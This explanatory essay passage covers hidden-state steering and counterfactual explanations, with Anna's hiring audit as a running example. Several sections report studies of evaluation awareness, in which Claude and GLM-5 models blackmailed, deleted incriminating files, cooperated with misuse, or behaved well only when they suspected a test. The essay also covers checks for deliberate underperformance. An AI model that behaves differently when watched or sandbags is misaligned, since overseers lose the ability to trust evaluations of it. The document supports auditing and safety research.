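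In the automated audits, subtracting the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector reduced verbalised awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The edited model behaved worse than an unedited Claude Opus 4.5 but better than an unedited Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

In other scenarios, about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned actions stayed close to zero even where verbalised awareness fell substantially. The edits also did not significantly change scores on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign that the model had been deliberately underperforming. However, an earlier paper, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), found that steering with SAE features could partly uncover such underperformance.

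Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic also studied the effect of suppressing this awareness in Claude Mythos.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them describes a different way to analyse hidden states. A second network translates the hidden states into short English descriptions, and a Claude model looks for places where these differ from what the original model wrote. In one long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the model gave sensible advice and nobody mentioned grading, but the descriptions included "reward-model scoring example".

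Other transcripts don't fit the idea that awareness produces good behaviour. In some, the descriptions indicated that the model represented the environment as fake and as a chance to take an unauthorised action, and the model took the action anyway. A model that represents its situation as unreal may treat misbehaviour as harmless, and Anthropic now scores its models on this in its audits. Removing evaluation awareness could therefore improve behaviour. These transcripts don't show how often that happens, because most came from an early snapshot and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. The descriptions also show only what accompanied a behaviour, since nobody edited the states to see whether the behaviour would change.

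### A vector about a bookshelf

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, a large model with public weights. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report credited to Smith, describes the results. The team used the blackmail scenario, steered all layers at once, and ran maths and tool-use tests to check that the edits had not badly damaged the model's abilities.

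The unrelated vectors also affected the model's behaviour. One came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, and it changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the vector from Hua and colleagues' prompts did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent remarks that the situation was a test.

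One possible reason is the way the method builds and scales its vectors. Two sentences that differ in a single word produce similar hidden states, and the small difference between them includes much that is unrelated to shelves. Scaling this difference up to a fixed strength magnifies the unrelated parts too. If a hundredth of a vector's squared length lies along an evaluation-awareness direction, its component in that direction is a tenth as long as the whole vector, which may be enough to matter in a sensitive scenario.

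On this account, the bookshelf vector changes blackmail by changing evaluation awareness, and the result is compatible with Anthropic's explanation. Awareness and blackmail moved in opposite directions, as that explanation predicts. But the vector could also affect both through something else, such as how cautiously the model acts, and then the intended vectors might do the same. The replication also found that a single vector could make GLM-5 verbalise awareness less often and misbehave less often in the runs where it didn't verbalise awareness, which suggests that more than one route is involved. According to Smith, the effects didn't always grow with the strength of the steering.

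The institute's researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect of evaluation awareness, but they advise caution about safety claims based on steering. Their result concerns a different model, and in Claude Opus 4.6 the unrelated vectors had much smaller effects than "Testing vs. Conversation". Still, their result shows that a handful of controls is too few. If the intended vector and the controls were all equally likely to have the largest effect, the intended one would have it 20% of the time with four controls and 1% of the time with 99. A tester with dozens of unrelated vectors could also check whether blackmail rises whenever awareness falls, regardless of what the vector is meant to represent.

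### Different ideas of a test

A model's behaviour may depend on what it takes a test to be measuring. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorts the remarks about testing in Qwen3-32B's written reasoning. In some, the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and in others that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case, depending on the steering. An edit that replaced one of these ideas with the other could therefore change behaviour a great deal while the model still treated the situation as a test. The GLM-5 team also tried vectors for what a test is meant to measure, and early results suggested that these work at least as well as vectors against evaluation awareness itself.

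*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a 2026 forum post, comes close to isolating such a change. It uses 270 pairs of prompts to steer Qwen3.6-27B between expecting an automated grader and expecting a human evaluator. Both cases involve evaluation, but steering towards the automated grader made the model's behaviour worse.

A reader commenting on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* repeated part of the experiment with separate vectors for the evaluator and the evaluation criterion. On a power-seeking scale, the unedited model scored 19. The score rose to 33 with the original vector and 42 with the evaluator vector, but fell to 13 with the criterion vector. A random vector gave 24, so a change of five or six points means little, but the two larger rises probably reflect the vectors' content. The reader called the work rushed, and scores on a scale are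 very different from blackmail, but the results illustrate how one contrast can combine two components with opposite effects.

The effect also varies between models, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness changed how readily open reasoning models complied with harmful requests, but by different amounts and in different directions.

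### Whether the model registers the edit

Steering may also leave traces that the model can detect. An edit meant to remove evaluation awareness might then partly restore it, because a strange internal state is a sign that someone is experimenting. The model might become more careful as a result, which would hide the effect the tester is looking for.

Models are not yet good at reporting such edits. *Steering Awareness* (2025) cites work by Lindsey in which Claude models detected injected vectors unreliably. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested five open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Two of them, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, distinguished steered runs from unedited ones better than chance, but failed when they also had to distinguish steering from a change to the text. They may therefore have detected only that something was irregular.

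Steering can make a model appear to detect an injected thought when it has only made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Steering moved the model towards "yes", but it did so equally on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The paper warns that larger models may behave differently.

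A model's denial that it noticed an edit is weak evidence that it registered nothing. *Steering Awareness* cites a study of open models in which signs of detection appeared in the middle layers and faded in the final ones. The paper itself shows that training can make much smaller models detect steering reliably, so models can acquire this ability even if they lack it by default. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) suggests that understanding how models detect edits could help testers monitor whether a model has registered one.

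Unrelated vectors of equal strength also help here. They should be about as noticeable as the intended vector, so a general reaction to being edited would appear with either one. They don't help if the model reacts specifically to losing a suspicion that the rest of the text supports.

### How the explanation meets the standards

The edits to Claude Sonnet 4.5 are valid on the eight or nine honeypot prompts where the decision flipped. On the remaining honeypot prompts and all the financial-crime prompts, steering produced no counterfactual in which the model misbehaves. The experiment therefore supports the explanation for some of the model's good decisions at most.

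Plausibility is largely untested. The researchers set the steering strength relative to the typical length of a hidden state, not to the difference between states on test-like and realistic versions of the same scenario. In the Opus 4.6 experiments, they added a vector at every layer, with a strength of one tenth of the typical length in the middle layer. These edits can accumulate. Ten edits in the same direction would move the state by its own typical length if nothing in between counteracted them.

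The edits are also less sparse than they look. Suppressing one SAE feature changes one item in the SAE's list of features, but fourteen different vectors all reduced verbalised awareness, so the concept doesn't seem to be represented in a single place in the model. The "Testing vs. Conversation" edit changes at least two things, since it also moves the model towards representing its situation as a conversation with a user. Anthropic notes that this doesn't fit the honeypots, in which the model receives automated instructions and no user is present.

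Causal consistency is a more serious problem. The model can recover its awareness from the unchanged text, as it can recover Anna's gender from her name. Anthropic checked for this in the blackmail scenario by using a second model to describe in words the hidden states at 50 random tokens from each response. A response counted as aware if any description mentioned a test. Steering almost eliminated verbalised awareness, but unverbalised awareness remained fairly common.

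This count may be too high, because the describing model has 50 chances per response to mention a test by mistake. If it did so at 2% of tokens, independently, it would flag 64% of responses from a model with no awareness. Even so, we can't conclude from the absence of blackmail under steering that awareness was irrelevant, because much of it may have survived the edit.

Changing the text avoids this difficulty. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open models depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. A tester could compare the effects of steering and of such a rewrite, just as Anna's auditor can compare her edit with a change of name. A tester could also edit the model's written reasoning. The recorded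 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments of this kind in which covert misbehaviour changed clearly but not completely. One guess is that deleting the visible remarks left the underlying awareness intact.

The best evidence for faithfulness comes from unedited runs. Anthropic sampled 1,000 responses to the honeypots from the earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. The prediction was weaker, but still better than chance, when the researchers measured the features on the prompt alone, before the model had written anything. The features therefore seem to play some part in ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of its variation.

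In one of the flipped decisions, with "Testing vs. Conversation" suppressed, the model deleted incriminating files without first reasoning about it in writing. Unedited models that misbehave in these scenarios usually reason in writing first. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have put the model into a mode in which it takes every available action, or may have degraded its reasoning. In either case, the run would not show what the model does when it believes a situation is real.

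The explanation is weakest on specificity. A vector might combine evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave ethically, so subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' labels mention good or bad conduct. But vectors made from sentences about a bookshelf changed the rate of blackmail in GLM-5, even though those sentences don't mention conduct either.

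Suspicion is also useful outside tests. Someone who wants a deployed model's help with a fraud may invent an unlikely story, and a model that thinks the story is fake has good reason to refuse. Anthropic gives two possible explanations for why Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more with misuse after the edit. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than tests indicate. Or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, which it would also do in real use. If the second explanation is right, the edit removes a safeguard that the deployed model would still have.

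### Models trained to behave differently under test

Researchers can check the method on a model they have trained to behave one way in tests and another way elsewhere, because they already know what its behaviour depends on. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* uses a model fine-tuned for evaluation awareness and separates directions for the context from directions for the behaviour. The separation matters because editing the behaviour direction would change what the model does whether or not it still represented the context as a test.

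A full check needs two trained models, one that behaves well only in tests and one that behaves well everywhere. Steering against evaluation awareness should make the first misbehave in a test and should not change the second's behaviour. If the first keeps behaving well, the steering is too weak or misses the representation the model uses. If the second misbehaves too, the steering causes bad behaviour by itself. After the GLM-5 result, the second model is as important as the first.

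Success on both would show that the vectors can expose test-dependent behaviour, at least when training has put it there. It would make a negative result on a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 more informative, because testers would know the method can find such behaviour. It would not establish that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because of evaluation awareness. Deliberate training may tie the behaviour to one clear signal, whereas ordinary training may spread it over many representations that no single vector captures. Researchers can also confirm the result on the deliberately trained model by observing how it behaves outside tests, but for a new model in a high-stakes setting, that behaviour is what they are trying to predict.

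If the model misbehaved once the edit removed its awareness of being tested, this would not show why it had behaved well before. The same result would follow whether it had been hiding its intentions from testers or the test had merely reminded it of its principles. To help distinguish these explanations, the tester could keep the edit and add a reminder of ethical principles to the scenario, without hinting at a test. A model that only needed the reminder should then behave well again, but one that had been hiding its intentions would have no new reason to, unless it took the reminder as a sign that someone was watching.

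## What auditors can and cannot conclude

Auditors can edit a model's hidden states to form a hypothesis about its behaviour, to predict or change that behaviour, or to explain why the model made a particular decision. These uses have different requirements, so an edit that reliably changes a model's decisions can still mislead people about the reasons for them.

### Three uses of an edit

Suppose Anna's auditor erases directions for fifty concepts, one at a time, and notes which edits change the hiring model's answers. If she only wants ideas to test, wrong labels and unnatural states do little harm, because she will lose some time on a false lead but discover the mistake when she tests it.

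If the company wants to close a gender gap, the edit has to work on new CVs and have few side effects, but it doesn't have to be specific or faithful. Erasing a mixture of gender and part-time work could close the gap even if the model reacts only to part-time work. An auditor who wants to predict how the model will treat other applicants needs the edit to have the same effect as a real difference between CVs. Explaining Anna's rejection requires more of the edit than either of these uses.

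| Use | What the edit needs | What it can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hypothesis | A lead that someone can test | Nearly everything else |
| Changing behaviour | Validity on new inputs, few side effects | A correct label, faithfulness |
| Predicting behaviour | The same effect as a real change to the input | Faithfulness, if the match holds on new inputs |
| Explaining one decision | Validity, plausibility, causal consistency, specificity and faithfulness, for that input | An effect on other inputs |

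Even for finding hypotheses, a tool is only worth using if it suggests causes the auditor would not have thought of anyway. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked at four published cases in which a tool that describes hidden states in words had revealed the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models trained before the cases appeared. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, but choosing between hypotheses may often be harder than finding them.

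Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether such tools help with prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated whether a given change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. In some runs, it could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that answer questions about hidden states or describe them. None of the three improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the concept and the behaviour, but one of them stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. The study excluded steering and patching because running an edit comes close to running the experiment, so the result isn't evidence against using edits. It is evidence against inferring that a concept caused a behaviour just because the concept is present in the hidden states.

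### How the choice of edit shapes the explanation

Recourse researchers have long known that one decision can have many correct explanations. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine explanations that mention only a few features of an application. The choice of features rests on assumptions that applicants never see. One is that the spread of the data is enough to compare different features. An extra year in a job may count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different advice.

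The choice of which counterfactual to report can also hide the main reason for a decision. A method that looks for the easiest change will tend to recommend a higher income, even if the decision depended largely on the applicant's race. Barocas and colleagues argue that having to choose gives lenders a new kind of power. A lender could, for instance, describe the changes that would have earned the applicant a loan at the interest rate most profitable to the lender.

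Anna's auditor has even more choices. In the invented example from the discussion of sparsity, an edit to gender, an edit to part-time work and a mixture of the two each flipped Anna's answer. Five layers, three strengths and four ways of computing a direction already make 60 possible edits. If each had an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer merely by disturbing the model, the chance that at least one would flip it would be $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$. The true figure would be lower because edits to the same model have related effects, but a single flip found by trying many edits is still weak evidence.

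The auditor could make this mistake in good faith by trying one layer after another until the answer flips, then concluding that she has found the layer where the model uses gender. If she had started with directions for part-time work, the same search might have led her to report that the model uses part-time work. She can guard against this by choosing the layer, strength and direction on other CVs before she looks at Anna's, and by reporting every edit she tried. Wachter and colleagues similarly suggest that several different counterfactuals are often more informative than the single closest one.

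A developer can also deceive an auditor deliberately. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that seemed to offer men and women equally easy routes to approval. When the researchers slightly changed the men's data, in one example by half a year of age, the same search found much easier routes for them. For certain groups, the new routes required as little as one-twentieth of the original change. The manipulation did not make the models less accurate.

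The trick works on searches that improve a counterfactual in small steps. Such a search can end at different counterfactuals depending on where it starts, and the developer trains the model so that starting from the unaltered data leads to one that requires large changes to the input. Adding noise to the starting point, restricting the features and using a simpler model all made the search harder to manipulate.

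Slack and colleagues studied changes to inputs, but a developer might be able to do something similar with hidden states. The developer would train the model so that erasing gender in the layer auditors usually test has no effect, while gender still affects decisions by another route. An auditor would be harder to fool if they chose the layer only after receiving the model and also changed the names on the CVs.

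### Editing the prompt

The most direct alternative is to change the text and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with an AI investigator that notices an unexpected behaviour, proposes causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and measures how often the behaviour occurs before and after. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 explanations of a short program. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30. The names had apparently caused the mistake. Such an investigation costs about one to two dollars.

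An edited prompt affects every layer, but it can change more than one thing at once. An AI judge flagged about 10% of the test cases for this reason, and the researchers removed them. Edited prompts also do not show how the model computes its answer. The researchers do not treat the investigator's written explanations as established, because an explanation can be partly wrong even when each measured result is right.

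Edited prompts can show when a model's stated reasons are wrong. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models whether they wanted to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. Raising the stated probability of a problem changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decision in only 30% of cases, although at least 92% of its explanations mentioned the higher probability. Presenting the evidence as a named report that might exist, instead of as scattered records, changed between 48% and 80% of decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the explanations mentioned how the evidence was presented.

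Tafveez tested these changes on cases chosen because they seemed likely to respond. He points out that the results show what can determine a decision, but not how often it does. The same limit applies to Anna's case if the auditor picked her CV because the edit flipped the model's answer.

### Asking the model for a counterfactual

An auditor could also ask the hiring model what change would have made it accept Anna. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such answers on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. The datasets contained every combination of a few features, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and find the smallest change that would flip its prediction.

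When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but changed far more than necessary. Asked to alter a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little, and the share of valid counterfactuals on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. An unnecessarily large change is valid but uninformative, and one that is too small gives a false account of the model's behaviour.

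In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with film reviews and short reasoning problems. They tested ten models with between one billion and over 70 billion parameters. Each doubling in size raised the share of valid counterfactuals by about 12 percentage points, and the edited texts stayed close to the originals. But unlike Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, they could not check every possible text, so a much smaller edit might often have been enough to change the model's answer.

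When the models were asked to name the reasons for a prediction before altering the text, their edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages that human readers considered important, but they flipped the prediction less often. An auditor who judged the edits by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate explanations.

Ordinary explanations in words do contain some useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other AI models predict how 18 models would answer related questions, with and without the original model's explanation. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, their measure is

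$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

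It is unclear whether models have special knowledge of themselves. In one study, a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports that models trained to explain themselves generally did better than other models trained to explain them. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two models to predict the effects of prompt edits. An auditor should therefore test a model's account of itself like any other hypothesis. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs, so one test is not enough.

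### Comparing two prompts over the same response

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) combines edited prompts with edited hidden states. The researchers gave models descriptions of people's conduct and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. One version of each prompt added that the user thought so. They then kept the words of a finished response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities at every point under the two prompts. In Anna's case, an auditor could keep the model's written assessment fixed and see which words become more likely when a man's name replaces hers.

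Next, the researchers trained a small network to edit the hidden states in a middle layer so that one prompt would produce the other's probabilities. Let $D$ be the average difference between the two sets of probabilities before the edit, and $L$ the difference that remains after it. The edit recovers a share $1 - L/D$ of the effect. In a DeepSeek model, the edit recovered 47.8% when the network was trained to match the probabilities, but only 20.4% when it was trained to match the hidden states. In a Gemma model, training on the hidden states left the probabilities further from the target than no edit did. As with the steering methods that imitate a prompt, the edit that best reproduces the behaviour may not reproduce the hidden states that led to it.

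Im and colleagues therefore used their trained edits only to form hypotheses. The edits pointed to the words of the final question and to spaces, line breaks and punctuation in the response. The researchers tested these places by patching in the model's own hidden states from the other prompt. This recovered 16.2% of the effect in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Depending on the model and the places patched, it recovered about 2 to 8 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. These places matter, but most of the suggestion's effect remains unexplained.

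The table compares the four approaches:

| Standard | Hidden-state edit | Edited prompt | Model's own counterfactual | Same response, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | A rerun shows it | A rerun shows it | Needs a rerun, and often fails for small changes | Partial, measured as recovery |
| Plausibility | Often doubtful | Readers can judge it | Readers can judge it | Real prompts, but trained edits may be unnatural |
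| Sparsity | Depends on the coordinates | Readers can see the changes | Changes are often too large | Small change to the prompt, many edited positions |
| Causal consistency | Earlier layers stay unchanged | All layers respond | All layers respond if someone runs it | All layers respond, but the response stays fixed |
| Faithfulness | Needs further tests | Shows behaviour, not mechanism | Shows behaviour, not mechanism | Needs patching to test the mechanism |

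An edited CV is therefore the better starting point for a claim about how the model would have treated Anna with a different name. A hidden-state edit is more useful for testing whether the model's representation of gender caused the difference in treatment, or when nobody can write a suitable text. This can happen with evaluation awareness, because rewriting a scenario to be more realistic may change many other things about it.

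### What people learn from steering

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers using steering to correct an image classifier. In one task, words written on an image caused the wrong classification. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Participants first saw which SAE features seemed to influence the prediction, and later got sliders to weaken or strengthen those features.

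All eight participants corrected both errors. One corrected the first after four attempts without recognising the problem or finding the feature responsible, and so changed the model's behaviour without being able to explain it. Seven worked mainly by switching features off, which tests whether a feature is necessary. Only two tried strengthening other features.

Before participants could steer, two of them strongly trusted the explanations because they looked plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded. That is a better basis, but a corrected prediction shows only that the edit is valid. One participant called such a correction "a proof for the hypothesis", but that participant and four others acknowledged limits to their causal conclusions without being asked. Only one participant correctly understood what the sliders did. The participants always steered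 after seeing the explanations, so some of the change may reflect practice. Both errors had fairly obvious causes, and the study can't show how often a successful edit would convince people of a wrong cause.

Labarta and colleagues found only two earlier studies of steering with human users. In one, 190 people noticed when steering had made a text more emotional, and strong steering made the texts less coherent. In the other, researchers asked 12 people how easy a steering tool was to use. Neither study, nor Labarta and colleagues' own, tested whether people who use steering explain a model's decisions more accurately than people who don't.

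### What European law requires

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court added that it might be enough to state the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

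A counterfactual about Anna's CV fits that description well. One that erases a direction from the model's hidden state fits it less well, because the hidden state is not part of the data she submitted. Such an edit could still help establish which principles the model applies.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many hiring systems. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. After the EU amended the Act in 2026, the compliance deadline for most high-risk systems of this kind is now 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Whether the delay also covers Article 86 is less clear, because the article refers to these systems but is in a different part of the Act. Raposo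 (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for allowing more time without solving the Act's problems.

Neither law prescribes a technical method, so a company could satisfy a request with an explanation that is clear but unfaithful unless somebody checks it.

### An audit report on Anna's CV

Suppose the auditor tests the hiring model on 400 women's CVs for the accounting job, including Anna's. The auditor used none of these CVs to compute her "woman" direction or choose the layer. The model always gives its most probable answer. She also makes 240 control edits, using 200 random directions and 40 directions from unrelated pairs of sentences. She includes the 40 because a vector about a bookshelf changed GLM-5's behaviour. Each control edit disturbs the model as much as her own edit does. The figures are invented.

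| What she changes | CVs accepted | "No" to "yes" | "Yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 (30%) | – | – |
| Erases the "woman" direction | 156 (39%) | 48 | 12 |
| Erases it without its overlap with part-time work | 144 (36%) | 36 | 12 |
| Typical control edit | 122 (30.5%) | 14 | 12 |
| Control edit with the highest acceptance rate | 134 (33.5%) | 26 | 12 |
| Replaces the woman's name with a man's | 148 (37%) | 36 | 8 |

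Erasing the direction raises the acceptance rate by 9 percentage points, more than twice as much as any control edit, so a general disturbance probably doesn't explain the average effect. But a third of the rise disappears when she leaves out the overlap with part-time work. This part may come from the model's assumptions about women, or from a separate concept that the direction also contains.

The next table shows what she could write on the basis of these results:

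| Sentence | Do the figures support it? |
|---|---|
| "Erasing the direction raised the acceptance rate from 30% to 39%." | Yes. This is what she measured. |
| "The model accepts more of these CVs when they carry men's names." | Yes, for this job and the names she used. |
| "Being a woman lowers an applicant's chances by 9 percentage points." | No. The name change gives 7 points, and the edit without the overlap gives 6. |
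| "Gender played no part in the 232 rejections that the edit left unchanged." | No. Another reason may have been enough for a rejection. |
| "The model rejected Anna because she is a woman." | No. These are rates for a group, and her own case needs separate evidence. |

Anna is one of the 48 applicants whose answer changed from "no" to "yes" when the auditor erased the direction. But a typical control edit also changed 14 answers this way, so the change alone is weak evidence about her. Only 27 of the 48 also changed to "yes" when the CV was given a man's name. If Anna is among the other 21, erasing the direction changed her answer but changing the name on her CV did not, and the auditor should not present the first result as an explanation of her rejection.

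Suppose instead that Anna is among the 27. The auditor tries ten men's names and ten other women's names on her CV, and the model accepts it with eight of the men's names and none of the women's. Few control edits flip her answer. The claim that a man's name would have helped Anna then rests mainly on the edited CVs. The hidden-state edit adds evidence that the model's representation of gender was involved, provided that the flip survives the clamping test and the edit moves the output no more than a whole-state patch does. If both checks succeed, the auditor could write:

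> We tested the model on 400 women's CVs for one job. Replacing the women's names with men's raised the acceptance rate from 30% to 37%. Erasing a direction associated with gender raised it to 39%, while none of 240 control edits raised it above 33.5%. About a third of the effect of erasing the direction depends on a component it shares with part-time work. We chose this combination of layer and direction before running the test, after trying 12 combinations on other CVs. The model rejected this applicant's CV, but accepted it with eight of ten men's names and with none of ten other women's names. Erasing the direction also made the model accept it, and our checks found no sign that this depended on unusual activity in the network. We conclude that the model would probably have accepted this CV with a man's name, and that its representation of gender probably contributed to the rejection.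 We have not shown that gender was the only reason or identified every step by which it affected the decision.
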